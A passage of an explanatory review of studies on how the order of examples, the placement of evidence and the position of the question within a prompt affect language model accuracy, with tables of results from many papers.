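Both effects are much smaller than the swing from 54.3% to 93.4% in the 2021 experiments. With a standard deviation of about two points, the best and worst of ten random orders would typically be about six points apart. Some combinations of model and dataset were far less stable. On DBPedia, the standard deviation across orders was 8.8 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 6.1 for GPT-5 Nano, but only 0.5 for Gemma 3 27B. Larger models tended to be somewhat steadier, but GPT-5 Nano was more sensitive to order than most of the smaller open models. Randomness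 in its outputs may have contributed, since it would add to both measures.

Li and colleagues also searched for a good order by testing many orders on labelled development data. On classification, testing 16 to 32 random orders was enough to get more than 98% of the best order's accuracy, and about 250 labelled inputs were enough to choose well. The chosen order raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on DBPedia from an average of 32.6% to 63.7%. Most gains were much smaller, such as 58.9% to 61.3% for Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The orders did not carry over to other tasks. The best order for GSM8K gave an average accuracy of 14.5% on MATH, a harder set, which was about the same as with a random order (14.8%).

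### The pull towards frequent and late labels

A spread in accuracy doesn't show which answers a change of order favours. *Order Matters* attributes the 2021 result to reliance on early examples, but Zhao and colleagues reported the opposite.

Instruction tuning seems to weaken majority label bias, at least in the Salamandra models. It doesn't remove label bias altogether, since Reif and Schwartz still found large differences in accuracy between classes in instruction-tuned models.

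The evidence on late labels is more mixed. The vision-language models in *SMMILE* were up to 71 percentage points more accurate on medical questions when the last example had the correct answer than when an earlier one did. But the models could have been copying that answer or making better use of a relevant example.

In Qwen3-4B, the "brakes" described earlier cancel a pull towards late labels. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* traces this pull to attention heads (separate units of the attention operation) that collect labels from matching examples and favour late examples over early ones by 0.5 to 0.85 nats. Disabling the 24 brake heads raised the correct label's advantage over the other label by 1.39 nats, nearly tripling it, while disabling 24 random heads raised it by 0.22. So the brakes stop the model from simply following the last label, but they also reduce its confidence in the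 correct one. They may be stronger in some models than in others, which could help explain why only some models follow the last label.

Tan and colleagues found that Qwen2.5's predictions shifted away from the most recent labels in the prompt, the opposite of recency bias. This differs from a primacy effect, which would be a preference for the first example's label. The primacy effects reported for ChatGPT and Salamandra concern the order of the answer options in prompts without solved examples. These studies don't establish how strongly current instruction-tuned models favour the last label when they classify text.

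### Hundreds of examples

GPT-3 could take only a few dozen examples, whereas newer models can take thousands. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues, 2024) tested models, mainly of about 7 billion parameters, on five classification datasets with 6 to 151 labels. Shuffling 1,000 examples changed less than half as many predictions as shuffling 10. Higher accuracy may explain part of this. Going from 10 to 1,000 examples raised one Llama 2 model's accuracy by 36.8 points on average, so the model probably had fewer borderline answers for a shuffle to change.

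The choice of examples also mattered less as their number grew. On Banking77, retrieving the examples most similar to each query beat random selection by 51.5 points with one example but by only 4.9 with 1,500. Shuffling the retrieved examples instead of ordering them by relevance made no significant difference on any dataset, which is evidence against the idea that the most similar examples need a particular place in the list.

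These results are for random orders. When Bertsch and colleagues grouped 1,169 examples by label on Clinic-150, a set of user requests with 151 labels, a Llama 2 model lost 25.7 points. Grouping did little harm with few examples, since most labels appeared at most once. Bertsch and colleagues suggest that the model needs to see examples with different labels close together. Sorting a spreadsheet by category before pasting it into a prompt could therefore hurt results more than a typical random order would.

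*LongICLBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested models on prompts with 123 examples, three for each of 41 relations between people, places and organisations. When the examples were grouped by relation, some open base models, including Mistral 7B and InternLM2 7B, got only the relations near the end of the prompt right. The bias towards late labels found in 2021 would produce the same pattern. Grouping also reduced the accuracy of GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, by 20.3% and 22.3%, but their losses didn't depend on where a relation's examples were in the prompt.

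### When the examples are worked solutions

The finding that order matters less with more examples comes from classification. Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, used up to 128 examples that included a chain of thought, or written-out reasoning leading to the answer. They put each set of examples in five random orders and measured the standard deviation of accuracy across those orders. It stayed low on classification, as in the earlier work, but grew as they added examples on geometry, number theory and questions about detective stories, for both the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-14B and the reasoning model Qwen3-14B.

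A pull towards late labels can hardly explain this for the mathematics problems, where each example usually has a different answer. Chung and colleagues think the model learns a method from the solutions and learns it better when each one leads naturally to the next. To test this, they turn each solution into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together, so that an order of examples becomes a path from point to point. They measure how sharply the path turns at each example:

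```
turn at example i = angle between (e_i − e_(i−1)) and (e_(i+1) − e_i)
```

Here e_i is the embedding of the i-th example. Orders with a smaller total turn tended to give higher accuracy, with a correlation of −0.55 across three kinds of mathematics problem. The method therefore searches for a path with short steps and gentle turns. For 128 examples, the search takes less than a minute on an ordinary processor. The table compares the resulting order with the original order on GPT-5.2, a much newer and stronger model than those in most of these studies.

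| Task and order | 16 examples | 32 examples | 64 examples | 128 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry, original | 76.0 | 74.7 | 75.4 | 75.8 |
| Geometry, smooth | 81.2 | 78.1 | 80.8 | 76.0 |
| Number theory, original | 89.6 | 91.1 | 88.6 | 91.5 |
| Number theory, smooth | 89.3 | 92.6 | 92.0 | 91.9 |
| Detective stories, original | 80.5 | 82.5 | 83.8 | 85.7 |
| Detective stories, smooth | 80.5 | 83.1 | 85.1 | 88.3 |

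The original order is only one of many, so some of these gains could be luck. A more convincing test kept similar solutions together but made the turns sharp. The smooth order beat the sharp one in all 16 comparisons on geometry and number theory, with GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-14B. For GPT-5.2 on geometry, the difference was 7.7 points with 16 examples and 0.6 with 128. So order still affects a strong recent model, although its results don't show the effect growing with the number of examples.

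### Moving the whole block of examples

All these experiments rearranged examples within a list, whereas Cobbina and Zhou moved the whole list without changing it. They tested ten instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Llama 3, Mistral and Cohere families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They put the same five examples in one of four places: the start of the system prompt, the end of the system prompt, the start of the user message, or the end of the user message, after the question.

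The eight tasks were news topics (AGNews), inference between sentences (MNLI), science questions (ARC), exam questions (MMLU), finding answers in a passage (SQuAD), school mathematics (GSM8K) and two kinds of news summary (XSum and CNN/DailyMail). The table shows averages over the ten models, calculated from the paper's scores for each model. The first four rows show accuracy in percent. F1 and ROUGE-L measure how closely the wording of an answer matches a reference, here on a scale from 0 to 100.

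| Task | Start of system prompt | End of system prompt | Start of user message | After the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews | 80.4 | 80.5 | 79.6 | 77.3 |
| MNLI | 34.1 | 34.0 | 33.3 | 33.0 |
| ARC | 79.5 | 81.0 | 79.7 | 74.0 |
| MMLU | 68.8 | 69.4 | 68.7 | 45.0 |
| SQuAD (F1) | 77.9 | 78.2 | 77.1 | 61.0 |
| GSM8K (F1) | 29.2 | 34.7 | 35.2 | 31.7 |
| XSum (ROUGE-L) | 19.8 | 21.9 | 22.7 | 14.7 |
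| CNN/DailyMail (ROUGE-L) | 24.7 | 24.4 | 24.5 | 17.6 |

Cobbina and Zhou conclude that examples work best at the start of the prompt, with gains of up to 6 points. The averages give only weak support for this. The three positions before the question are within two points of each other on six of the eight tasks, and the start of the system prompt is the worst of the three on GSM8K and XSum. In the researchers' own statistical tests on MMLU, these three positions did not differ significantly, while the position after the question was significantly worse than each of them. (The MNLI row says little about position, since guessing among three answers would give 33%.)

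The abstract also reports that moving the examples after the question changed over 30% of predictions on question answering without making the answers more accurate. The paper's figures for the largest swing in accuracy are hard to reconcile. The introduction first puts it at 20 percentage points and later at 50, but in the detailed results the 8-billion-parameter Cohere model's accuracy on MMLU differed by 89 points, from 94% with the examples at the start of the system prompt to 5% with them after the question.

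Random guessing on MMLU's four options would give 25%, so a score of 5% suggests that the model mostly failed to answer in a usable form. Three models fell below 25% in this condition, and together they account for about 70% of the average loss on MMLU compared with placing the examples at the start of the user message. This probably happened because the prompt ended with a solved example instead of the question, so a model could continue with another example or respond to the solved one.

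Putting the examples last therefore moved them later and also meant that the prompt no longer ended with the question. The experiment can't separate these two effects, so the large loss is not evidence that examples work badly near the end of a prompt. Repeating the question after the examples would come closer to separating them, because the prompt would again end with the question. When the examples were at the start of the user message, they also came late, just before the question, and the models did about as well as with the examples in the system prompt.

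Larger models were generally less affected, but the effect did not shrink steadily with size. On MMLU, moving the examples from before the question to after it within the user message lowered Qwen's score by 12 points at 1.5 billion parameters and 28 at 7 billion, but raised it by one point at 72 billion. The same move lowered Llama 3's score by 34 points at 3 billion parameters, 1 at 8 billion and 4 at 70 billion. The best position also varied by model. The smallest Qwen did best with the examples in the system prompt on most tasks, while Llama 3 70B more often did best with them at the start of the user message.

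The most striking exception is Llama 3 70B on GSM8K. Its F1 score was about 6 with the examples in the system prompt, 12 with them at the start of the user message and 42 with them after the question. These scores probably don't reflect its mathematical ability, since the 8B model scored 38 or more in every position. F1 compares wording, so a model that gave only the correct number could score badly against a reference with a full solution. Moving the examples may have changed the length of the 70B model's answers more than their accuracy.

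Cobbina and Zhou also tested six of the models on much longer prompts, which asked for summaries of book chapters and contained five examples and about 23,000 tokens in all. Placing the examples last gave the best ROUGE-L score for Qwen 7B, Qwen 72B and Llama 3 70B, and the worst for Qwen 1.5B, Llama 3 3B and Llama 3 8B. Qwen 72B scored 16.9 with the examples last and 12.0 with them at the start of the system prompt.

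## Is information near the end of a long prompt used better?

When Cobbina and Zhou moved solved examples to the end of the prompt, they also moved the question. Experiments on where to place evidence avoid this by keeping the question fixed, usually at the end, and moving only the passage that contains the answer. *Lost in the Middle* popularized this design in 2023, and its title became the name for models' weaker use of information in the middle of a prompt.

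### The U-shaped curve of 2023

Liu and colleagues used 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, and counted a reply as correct if it contained any accepted answer. For comparison, they also ran the models with no passages and with only the passage containing the answer. The table shows percent accuracy with 20 passages.

| Model | No passages | Answer in 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | Answer passage only |
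|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 56.1 | 75.8 | 57.2 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 63.2 | 88.3 |
| Claude-1.3 | 48.3 | 59.9 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 76.1 |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 31.5 | 53.7 | 51.8 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 56.3 | 81.9 |
| LongChat-13B | 35.0 | 68.6 | 57.4 | 55.3 | 52.5 | 55.0 | 83.4 |

The paper's best-known result is that GPT-3.5-Turbo did worse with the answer in the tenth passage than with no passages. This isn't evidence for putting the important passage last. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 12.6 points higher with the answer in the first passage than in the last, and LongChat scored 13.6 points higher. Claude and MPT did slightly better with the answer at the end than at the start, but their best and worst positions were less than five points apart. Distractors lowered both models' accuracy far more than position did. MPT fell from 81.9% with the answer passage alone to 56.3% with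 the answer at its best position among 20 passages.

Some of the early advantage may arise because the distractors were sorted from most to least relevant, and a model may have learned from its training text that the best search result comes first. When the researchers shuffled the distractors and told the models that the order was random, accuracy fell slightly for answers at the very start and rose slightly for those in the middle and at the end, but the accuracy curve remained U-shaped.

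In a second task, the prompt contained 75, 140 or 300 pairs of random identifiers, and the model had to return the partner of a given one. Claude-1.3 was nearly perfect at every length, but the version of GPT-3.5-Turbo with a longer context window (the maximum length of text a model can take) fell to 45.6% accuracy with 300 pairs when the matching pair was in the worst position. Giving the identifier to look up both before and after the list made every model nearly perfect. With the Wikipedia passages, putting the question on both sides raised accuracy slightly when the answer was in the first passage and lowered it slightly elsewhere.

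The early advantage appeared even without instruction tuning, whose data often puts the instruction first. The base version of MPT-30B had a U-shaped curve, with a gap of nearly 10 points between its best and worst positions, compared with about 4 after tuning. In the Llama 2 family, size mattered more than tuning. The 7B models, base and chat, did best with late evidence and gained almost nothing from early evidence, while the 13B and 70B models did better with evidence at either end than in the middle. Tuning halved the gap in the 13B model, from 20 points to 10, and hardly changed it in the 70B model. GPT-4, tested on 500 of the questions, was more accurate than the other models but also had a U-shaped curve.

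### Longer prompts favoured the end

Tests on much longer prompts gave different results. Anthropic's *Prompt engineering for Claude's long context window* (2023) describes recall tests on documents of about 70,000 and 95,000 tokens, made from random sections of a government publication that appeared after the models' training data ended. Claude wrote multiple-choice questions about the sections, and Anthropic dropped those that its small model, Claude Instant 1.2, got wrong even when it saw only the relevant section. Anthropic then placed the relevant section at the beginning, middle or end of the long document.

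Claude Instant did worse the further the relevant section was from the end. Claude 2, the larger model, did only slightly worse with middle sections at 95,000 tokens. Adding solved examples and asking for relevant quotes before the answer helped Claude Instant with early and middle sections, but could hurt it with late ones. The examples came between the document and the answer, and Anthropic suggests that this added distance caused the harm.

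Anthropic also suggested that prompt length might explain why its results differed from those of *Lost in the Middle*, whose prompts it said averaged 15,000 tokens. Only the prompts with the longest lists of identifiers were about that long. The question-answering prompts averaged at most about 4,400 tokens when counted with Claude's tokenizer, so the difference in length was larger than Anthropic supposed.

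Yen, Gao and colleagues (2024) extended the analysis to 128,000 tokens in *HELMET*, a set of long-context tests they ran on 59 models. They placed the needed item at six evenly spaced depths, in lists of identifiers and among retrieved passages that lacked the answer. The models generally did best when the item was near the end. Some, such as Llama 3, still had an advantage when it was at the very start, but in long inputs models often did better with items in the middle than at the start, the opposite of what a U-shaped curve would predict.

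Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, tried to reconcile these results by measuring length as a share of the model's context window. A prompt of 8,000 tokens fills an 8K window but only a sixteenth of a 128K one. They tested six open instruction-tuned models with windows from 8K to 128K, putting a short relevant text at the start, middle or end of irrelevant filler, and used two simple measures:

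```
primacy = accuracy(start) − accuracy(middle)
recency = accuracy(end) − accuracy(middle)
```

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model scores 90% when the key information is at the start of a short prompt, 75% when it is in the middle and 88% when it is at the end. The primacy effect (start minus middle) is 15 points and the recency effect (end minus middle) is 13, so the curve is U-shaped. If a longer prompt lowers only the score at the start, to 70%, primacy becomes −5 points and recency stays at 13. The middle is then no longer the worst position, even though its score is still 75%.

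When prompts filled up to about half of the context window, accuracy was lowest with the relevant text in the middle. In longer prompts, accuracy with the text at the start dropped to the level of the middle or below it, while accuracy with the text at the end held up. With a full window, Llama 3 70B did best with the relevant text at the end, second best with it in the middle, and worst with it at the start.

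Anthropic's documents filled most of a 100,000-token window, and many of the models in *HELMET* have 128K windows, so the late advantage in both fits this account. *Lost in the Middle* fits less well, because its 20-passage prompts filled about 72% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's 4K window and 18% of the 16K version's, yet the two versions' scores differed by at most 0.3 points at any position. The share of the window that a prompt fills therefore can't be the only factor.

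Veseli and colleagues also separated finding a fact from reasoning with it. In one example, Julie is younger than Julian, and Samantha is younger than Julie. The retrieval question was whether Julie is younger than Julian, and the reasoning question was whether Samantha is younger than Julian. Qwen2.5-32B got the reasoning question right 82% of the time when it answered the retrieval question correctly, and 38% of the time when it didn't. For some models, reasoning accuracy hardly varied with position when they had answered the retrieval question correctly. Position therefore seems to affect mainly whether a model finds the fact, but the correlation between the two answers doesn't prove that one failure caused the other.

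### Twenty documents in newer models

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind *Order Matters*, ran the broadest recent test in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*. They repeated the 20-document design on eight models, from Qwen3-1.7B to GPT-5.2 and the 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek-V4, with 500 questions in each of four languages. The answer was in the first, fifth, tenth, fifteenth or twentieth document, and the question came after all of them. The table shows the gap in percentage points between each model's best and worst positions, without a reasoning mode.

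| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 6.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 2.3 | 3.0 | 4.3 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.8 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.3 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2.1 | 3.8 | 6.3 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

In 2023, GPT-3.5-Turbo had a gap of 22 points on the same measure. Most of the newer models still did somewhat better with the answer at the beginning or the end than in the middle, but in English only the smallest model had a gap of more than four points. The smallest gaps may be due to chance, because 2.1 points is only about ten questions out of 500, and the best of five scores will be higher than the worst even if they differ only by chance.

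Li and colleagues conclude that larger models have less position bias. Most of the improvement comes between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, and the English figures show no trend from 30 billion up. Arabic is the clearest exception to the improvement, since both DeepSeek models had gaps of more than six points there, nearly as large as Qwen3-1.7B's.

The comparison with 2023 isn't exact, because the 2026 distractors were random documents from the same dataset, while the 2023 distractors were documents that a search system had found relevant but that didn't contain the answer. A random document about another subject is easier to dismiss. But easier distractors can't explain the whole improvement, because Liu and colleagues also tried random distractors, and their models' accuracy rose but still depended on where the answer was.

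### Moving the correct answer option

The same researchers ran about 14,000 English multiple-choice questions from MMLU four times each, with the correct answer appearing once each as option A, B, C and D. The options always appeared in alphabetical order.

Unlike a gap in the document test, a gap here can reflect a bias toward one answer, which is closer to the label biases in the 2021 study than to a failure to find evidence. Suppose a model can answer 60% of the questions and picks A for the rest. It will score 100% when A is always correct and 60% when A is never correct, a gap of 40 points, even though it has read every option equally well. Because A was always listed first, the test also can't separate a bias toward the letter from a bias toward the first position.

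The table shows the gap between the best and worst positions in percentage points, with and without a chain of thought (CoT).

| Model | No examples | Five examples | No examples, CoT | Five examples, CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 19.8 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
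| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

The largest gap, 56.9 points, appeared when the correct answer moved from A to B for Qwen3-1.7B with five solved examples in the prompt. Without examples, the gap was 15.3 points. Examples also widened the gap for Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V3.2. As one explanation, Li and colleagues suggest that some letters may have been correct more often than others in the examples, which would make this another case of majority label bias. They didn't test this idea because they used only one standard set of examples.

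When the prompt had no examples, adding "Let's think step by step" reduced the gap in six of the eight models. Five examples with written reasoning produced a smaller gap than five direct examples in every model except GPT-5.2, where the gap rose from 2.2 to 8.1 points. The first option generally had the advantage, so these results don't support placing the right answer late.

Gaps were often wider in other languages, even with a chain of thought and no examples. Qwen3-32B had a gap of 2.9 points in English but 29.5 in Arabic, and Qwen3-30B had 3.4 in English but 27.5 in Japanese. GPT-5.2's gap rose from 3.6 in English to 20.8 in Chinese, where Qwen3-1.7B's was 19.5. DeepSeek-V4 was the steadiest, with a gap of at most 3.4 points in any of the five languages. A model that seems unaffected by position in English may therefore be affected by it in other languages.

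### Reasoning models

Li and colleagues describe reasoning models as nearly immune to position bias. They tested DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4 with and without a long chain of thought. With 20 documents in the prompt, reasoning made both models' accuracy vary less with the position of the relevant document. On multiple-choice questions, reasoning reduced V3.2's bias. V4 already had little bias, and reasoning made it less accurate, perhaps because it overthought simple questions.

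To find the cause, the researchers examined 65 questions that V3.2 answered correctly at more of the five positions with reasoning than without. Without reasoning, the model had failed to reconcile conflicting documents in 25 of them and had missed the most relevant document in 18. The researchers found no clear reason for the other 22. This fits the idea that writing out a comparison of the documents makes up for processing some of them poorly at first.

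Near-immunity to position effects on 20 short documents doesn't extend to every task. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) tested nine recent models on reasoning tasks in prompts padded with filler. When the filler contained only questions, putting the target in the middle lowered accuracy by 22 to 94 points in all of the first five models tested, at both 32,000 and 64,000 tokens. Four newer models did much better when the filler included solutions, and at 64,000 tokens three of them came within six points of their accuracy with the target at the end. But all four still lost accuracy with questions-only filler. The models ran with different reasoning settings, which didn't predict which models had large losses.

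### Position in retrieval systems

Many commercial systems answer questions by retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system searches a collection and pastes the best passages into the prompt. In *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025) found that putting the best passages where the model uses them best barely improves these systems, despite what the controlled experiments seem to suggest, because a real search system also returns misleading passages.

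They measured how misleading a passage is by giving a model the passage and a question the passage doesn't answer, and telling the model to decline if it can't find the answer. The passage's distracting effect is the probability that the model answers anyway. They called a passage a weak distractor if this probability was below 20% and a hard one if it was above 80%. The next table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B with five passages, exactly one of them relevant.

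| Other passages | Relevant passage 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak distractors only | 80.8 | 79.0 | 79.2 | 79.9 | 82.7 |
| One hard distractor, in 3rd place | 75.1 | 73.8 | – | 72.4 | 76.7 |
| One hard distractor, in 5th place | 72.9 | 71.5 | 71.6 | 73.2 | – |

When the distractors were weak, performance was best with the relevant passage next to the question, but the best and worst positions differed by less than four points. A single hard distractor lowered performance by more than that wherever the relevant passage was, and it did more harm when it came last than when it was in the middle. Placing a passage last therefore increases its influence, whether it is relevant or misleading.

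In practice, the two appear together. With modern search systems, more than 60% of questions had at least one hard distractor among the top ten results, usually near the top of the ranking. Cuconasu and colleagues then gave four models the top five passages from a strong search system in several orders. In the table, "Favoured slots" means the highest-ranked passages went in the positions where that model had done best in the controlled test.

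| Model | Best passage first | Best passage last | Favoured slots | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 65.8 | 68.0 | 67.3 | 66.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.5 | 71.3 | 71.7 | 71.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.1 | 69.6 | 69.6 | 69.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.3 | 74.4 | 74.3 | 74.6 |

No order differed significantly from a random one. Putting the best-ranked passage last scored higher than putting it first in all four models, but by only 0.1 points in the largest. The prompts contained five short passages and factual questions, so the result may not hold for a report or a contract, where nobody has ranked the paragraphs.

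### Why the studies disagree

Three results for DeepSeek-V3.2 help explain the disagreements. With 20 English documents, it had a gap of 2.1 points. It was also nearly perfect at every depth in *Not All Needles Are Found* (Ebrahimzadeh and Salili, 2026), which hid invented facts in Balzac's novels and filled context windows of up to a million tokens, depending on the model. Yet in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, it lost 14 points at 8,000 tokens when the target was in the middle of questions-only filler, and at least 22 points in longer prompts. Since the model was the same, the differences must come from the tasks, the surrounding text and the settings.

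Difficulty matters because a model that answers everything correctly can't do better in one place than in another. In *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash found all 26 simple facts wherever they were, even near its limit of about a million tokens. This doesn't show that it would combine facts equally well at any depth. Position did affect inference in the Balzac test, where Claude Haiku 4.5's score for drawing inferences from the hidden facts fell to nearly 50% in the middle of the text and recovered towards the end.

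The surrounding text can make the same question easier or harder. An invented fact about a character stands out more in a novel than a mathematics problem does among hundreds of similar problems. The small gaps in the 2026 document test may likewise be partly due to its random distractors. In a retrieval system, hard distractors can hide a position effect when they occupy the same favoured positions as the answer.

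Veseli and colleagues found that prompt length changes the shape of the curve as well as its depth, so a test at 4,000 tokens and one at 100,000 can show opposite effects for the start of a prompt and both be correct. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) argues more generally that task scores mix a model's own bias toward certain positions with the effects of length and task difficulty. Spreading the evidence through the prompt adds another complication. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili scattered ten facts through a full context window in nine patterns. GPT-5-mini got all ten right when most were near the two ends and none when they clustered in the centre. The researchers treat this as strong statistical evidence, but the ten answers in each case came from a single prompt, so one bad run could have produced all ten failures. Claude Haiku got at most 20% of the inferences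 right even with the facts near the ends.

Some results are evidence against a late advantage. *Lost-in-the-Later* (2025) found that models used the later parts of a context less, though the context was only 50 sentences long. This was true of reasoning models too, and the effect was stronger in Danish than in English. Shuffling the sentences changed the pattern by only about 5%, so it didn't depend on the original text having its main points first. The result may differ from those of the search tasks because this task required using the whole context rather than finding one answer in it. In the Balzac test, telling GPT-5-mini to say when the text lacked an answer made it wrongly refuse to answer, mostly when the facts were in the middle or later parts of long prompts.

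These experiments don't show that late evidence has a general advantage. When the task is to find one passage and the question comes last, models have usually done at least as well with the evidence at the end as in the middle. Whether they do better than with evidence at the start has depended on the model and prompt length. GPT-3.5-Turbo did much better with early evidence in short prompts, while Claude Instant did much better with late evidence in long ones. For several newer models, the difference on simple questions is too small to matter.

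None of these experiments included Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, the strongest public models at the end of 2026. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) includes some position probes of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, run in August. Li and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 only with its reasoning mode off, so the claim of near-immunity is based on two models from one company.

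## Should the question come before or after the material?

The experiments on late evidence mostly kept the question at the end of the prompt and moved the passage containing the answer. Other experiments kept the material in place and moved the question or the instruction that describes the task. Researchers often move the question and the instruction together, so we can't tell from some results which one mattered.

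### Early tests with conflicting results

*BAMBOO* (Dong, Tang and colleagues, 2023), a set of tests on long texts, compared putting the instructions, including any question, before and after the text. It tested ChatGPT and three open models with 6 or 7 billion parameters, on prompts of up to 4,000 and up to 16,000 tokens. On multiple-choice questions about research papers and meetings, accuracy averaged 42.3% with the instructions first and 50.4% with them last. Most of the gain came from the open models. On the longer meetings, moving the instructions to the end raised ChatGLM2's accuracy from 34% to 61% but lowered ChatGPT's from 78% to 75%, a difference of three questions out of 100.

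The result was the opposite when the models had to name the speaker of the last line in a dialogue. Accuracy averaged 19.6% with the instructions first and 10.3% with them last. The task's format may explain this. Each line of the dialogue ends with "said by" and a name, and only the last name is missing. If the instructions come first, the prompt can end with the unfinished line, which a next-token predictor would complete. Instructions placed after the dialogue separate that line from the answer.

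Gupta, Sharma and Zhao (2024), in *Systematic Evaluation of Long-Context LLMs on Financial Concepts*, also got better results with the instructions first. They put up to 4,010 financial news articles in one prompt and asked the model to list every article that met some condition, such as being about a given company or expressing a given sentiment about it. GPT-4-Turbo did considerably worse when the instructions came only after the articles. It may be easier for the model to check each article if it already knows the condition. The researchers tested the position of the instructions only on GPT-4-Turbo, so the result may not apply to other models.

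In *LongIns*, Gavin, Zheng and colleagues (2024) gave models a long list of answered questions and asked which answers were wrong. They report that most models did better when the instruction appeared before every question than when it appeared only once, at the start. GPT-4o's F1 score at 16,000 tokens rose from 31.5 to 51.2, while GPT-3.5-Turbo's fell from 12.2 to 7.6. These figures are doubtful. The caption of the table with the higher GPT-4o score describes a version of the test that also mixes different kinds of task, and six open models have identical scores in both tables, which is probably a copying error.

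### Reasoning problems with the question first

*LongReason* provides a larger test. Ling and colleagues took 794 short multiple-choice problems, rewrote the background of each as several passages, and scattered these among irrelevant passages. The question mentions a name or an event so that the model can tell which passages matter. The prompt asks the model to reason step by step. The table shows percent accuracy with the question placed after and before all the passages.

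| Model | Position of question | 8K tokens | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Last | 77.8 | 79.7 | 77.8 | 78.9 | 78.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | First | 68.2 | 70.4 | 68.6 | 67.0 | 66.7 |
| GPT-4o | Last | 77.3 | 76.8 | 74.9 | 74.0 | 73.4 |
| GPT-4o | First | 75.4 | 72.9 | 69.1 | 65.3 | 66.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Last | 73.0 | 70.1 | 68.5 | 68.2 | 66.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | First | 68.6 | 67.8 | 66.5 | 64.7 | 66.2 |

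Putting the question first lowered Gemini's accuracy by 9 to 12 points at every prompt length. With the question last, adding 120,000 tokens of irrelevant text did not lower its accuracy, so the question's position affected this model far more than the prompt's length. With the question first, GPT-4o lost only 2 points at 8,000 tokens but 7 to 9 at the two longest lengths. Claude lost 2 to 4 points in the shorter prompts and none at 128,000 tokens, mainly because its accuracy with the question last had dropped by 7 points.

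Ok and Lee found a bigger effect in much shorter prompts. They tested 21 models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters on reading comprehension. Accuracy averaged 69.3% with the passage first and 54.5% with the question and answer options first. Removing the passage gave nearly the same accuracy as putting it last, so these models apparently made little use of a passage that came after the options. The gap was 6 to 7 points for passages of about 70 tokens and more than 20 points for passages of about 200 to 300 tokens.

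When Ok and Lee asked the models to reason step by step, the gap fell from 14.7 to 7.5 points. The reasoning comes after the whole prompt, so the model can use it to compare the options with the passage. This may be one reason the gaps in *LongReason* were smaller despite its much longer prompts, though its models were also far larger.

There is one reported case in which putting the question first worked better. *Emulating Retrieval Augmented Generation via Prompt Engineering for Enhanced Long Context Comprehension* (Park, Atarashi and colleagues, 2025) tested three prompt orders with GPT-4o-mini, which was asked to tag the relevant parts of a long text, summarise them and reason from the summaries. On questions that required two facts from 64,000 tokens of text, the question-first order had the highest accuracy, 44%, and the lowest was 28%.

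This is weak evidence. Each score was based on 25 questions, and the best and worst orders differed by only four correct answers. On another of the three tasks, a different order sometimes scored highest. The paper also reports an output limit of 20 tokens, far too few for the tags, summaries and reasoning specified in the prompt.

### One maths problem among many

*LongReason* separates a question from its background. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* instead keeps the facts and question of a school maths problem together and moves them from the end of the prompt to the middle. The rest of the prompt is filler that the model doesn't need to solve the problem.

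The researchers tested nine models with prompts of 8,000, 32,000 and 64,000 tokens. They used three kinds of filler: other maths problems with worked solutions, the same kind of problems without solutions, and ordinary prose from Wikipedia and news articles. Each condition had 50 problems. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the problem moved from the end to the middle of the two kinds of maths filler. The last four models are the newer releases. (The dash marks a condition missing from the main results.)

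| Model | Solved, 8K | Solved, 32K | Solved, 64K | Unsolved, 8K | Unsolved, 32K | Unsolved, 64K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −86 | −84 | −94 | – | −90 | −88 |
| MiMo-v2-Flash | −12 | −24 | −88 | −76 | −20 | −94 |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | −12 | −20 | −34 | −26 | −30 | −48 |
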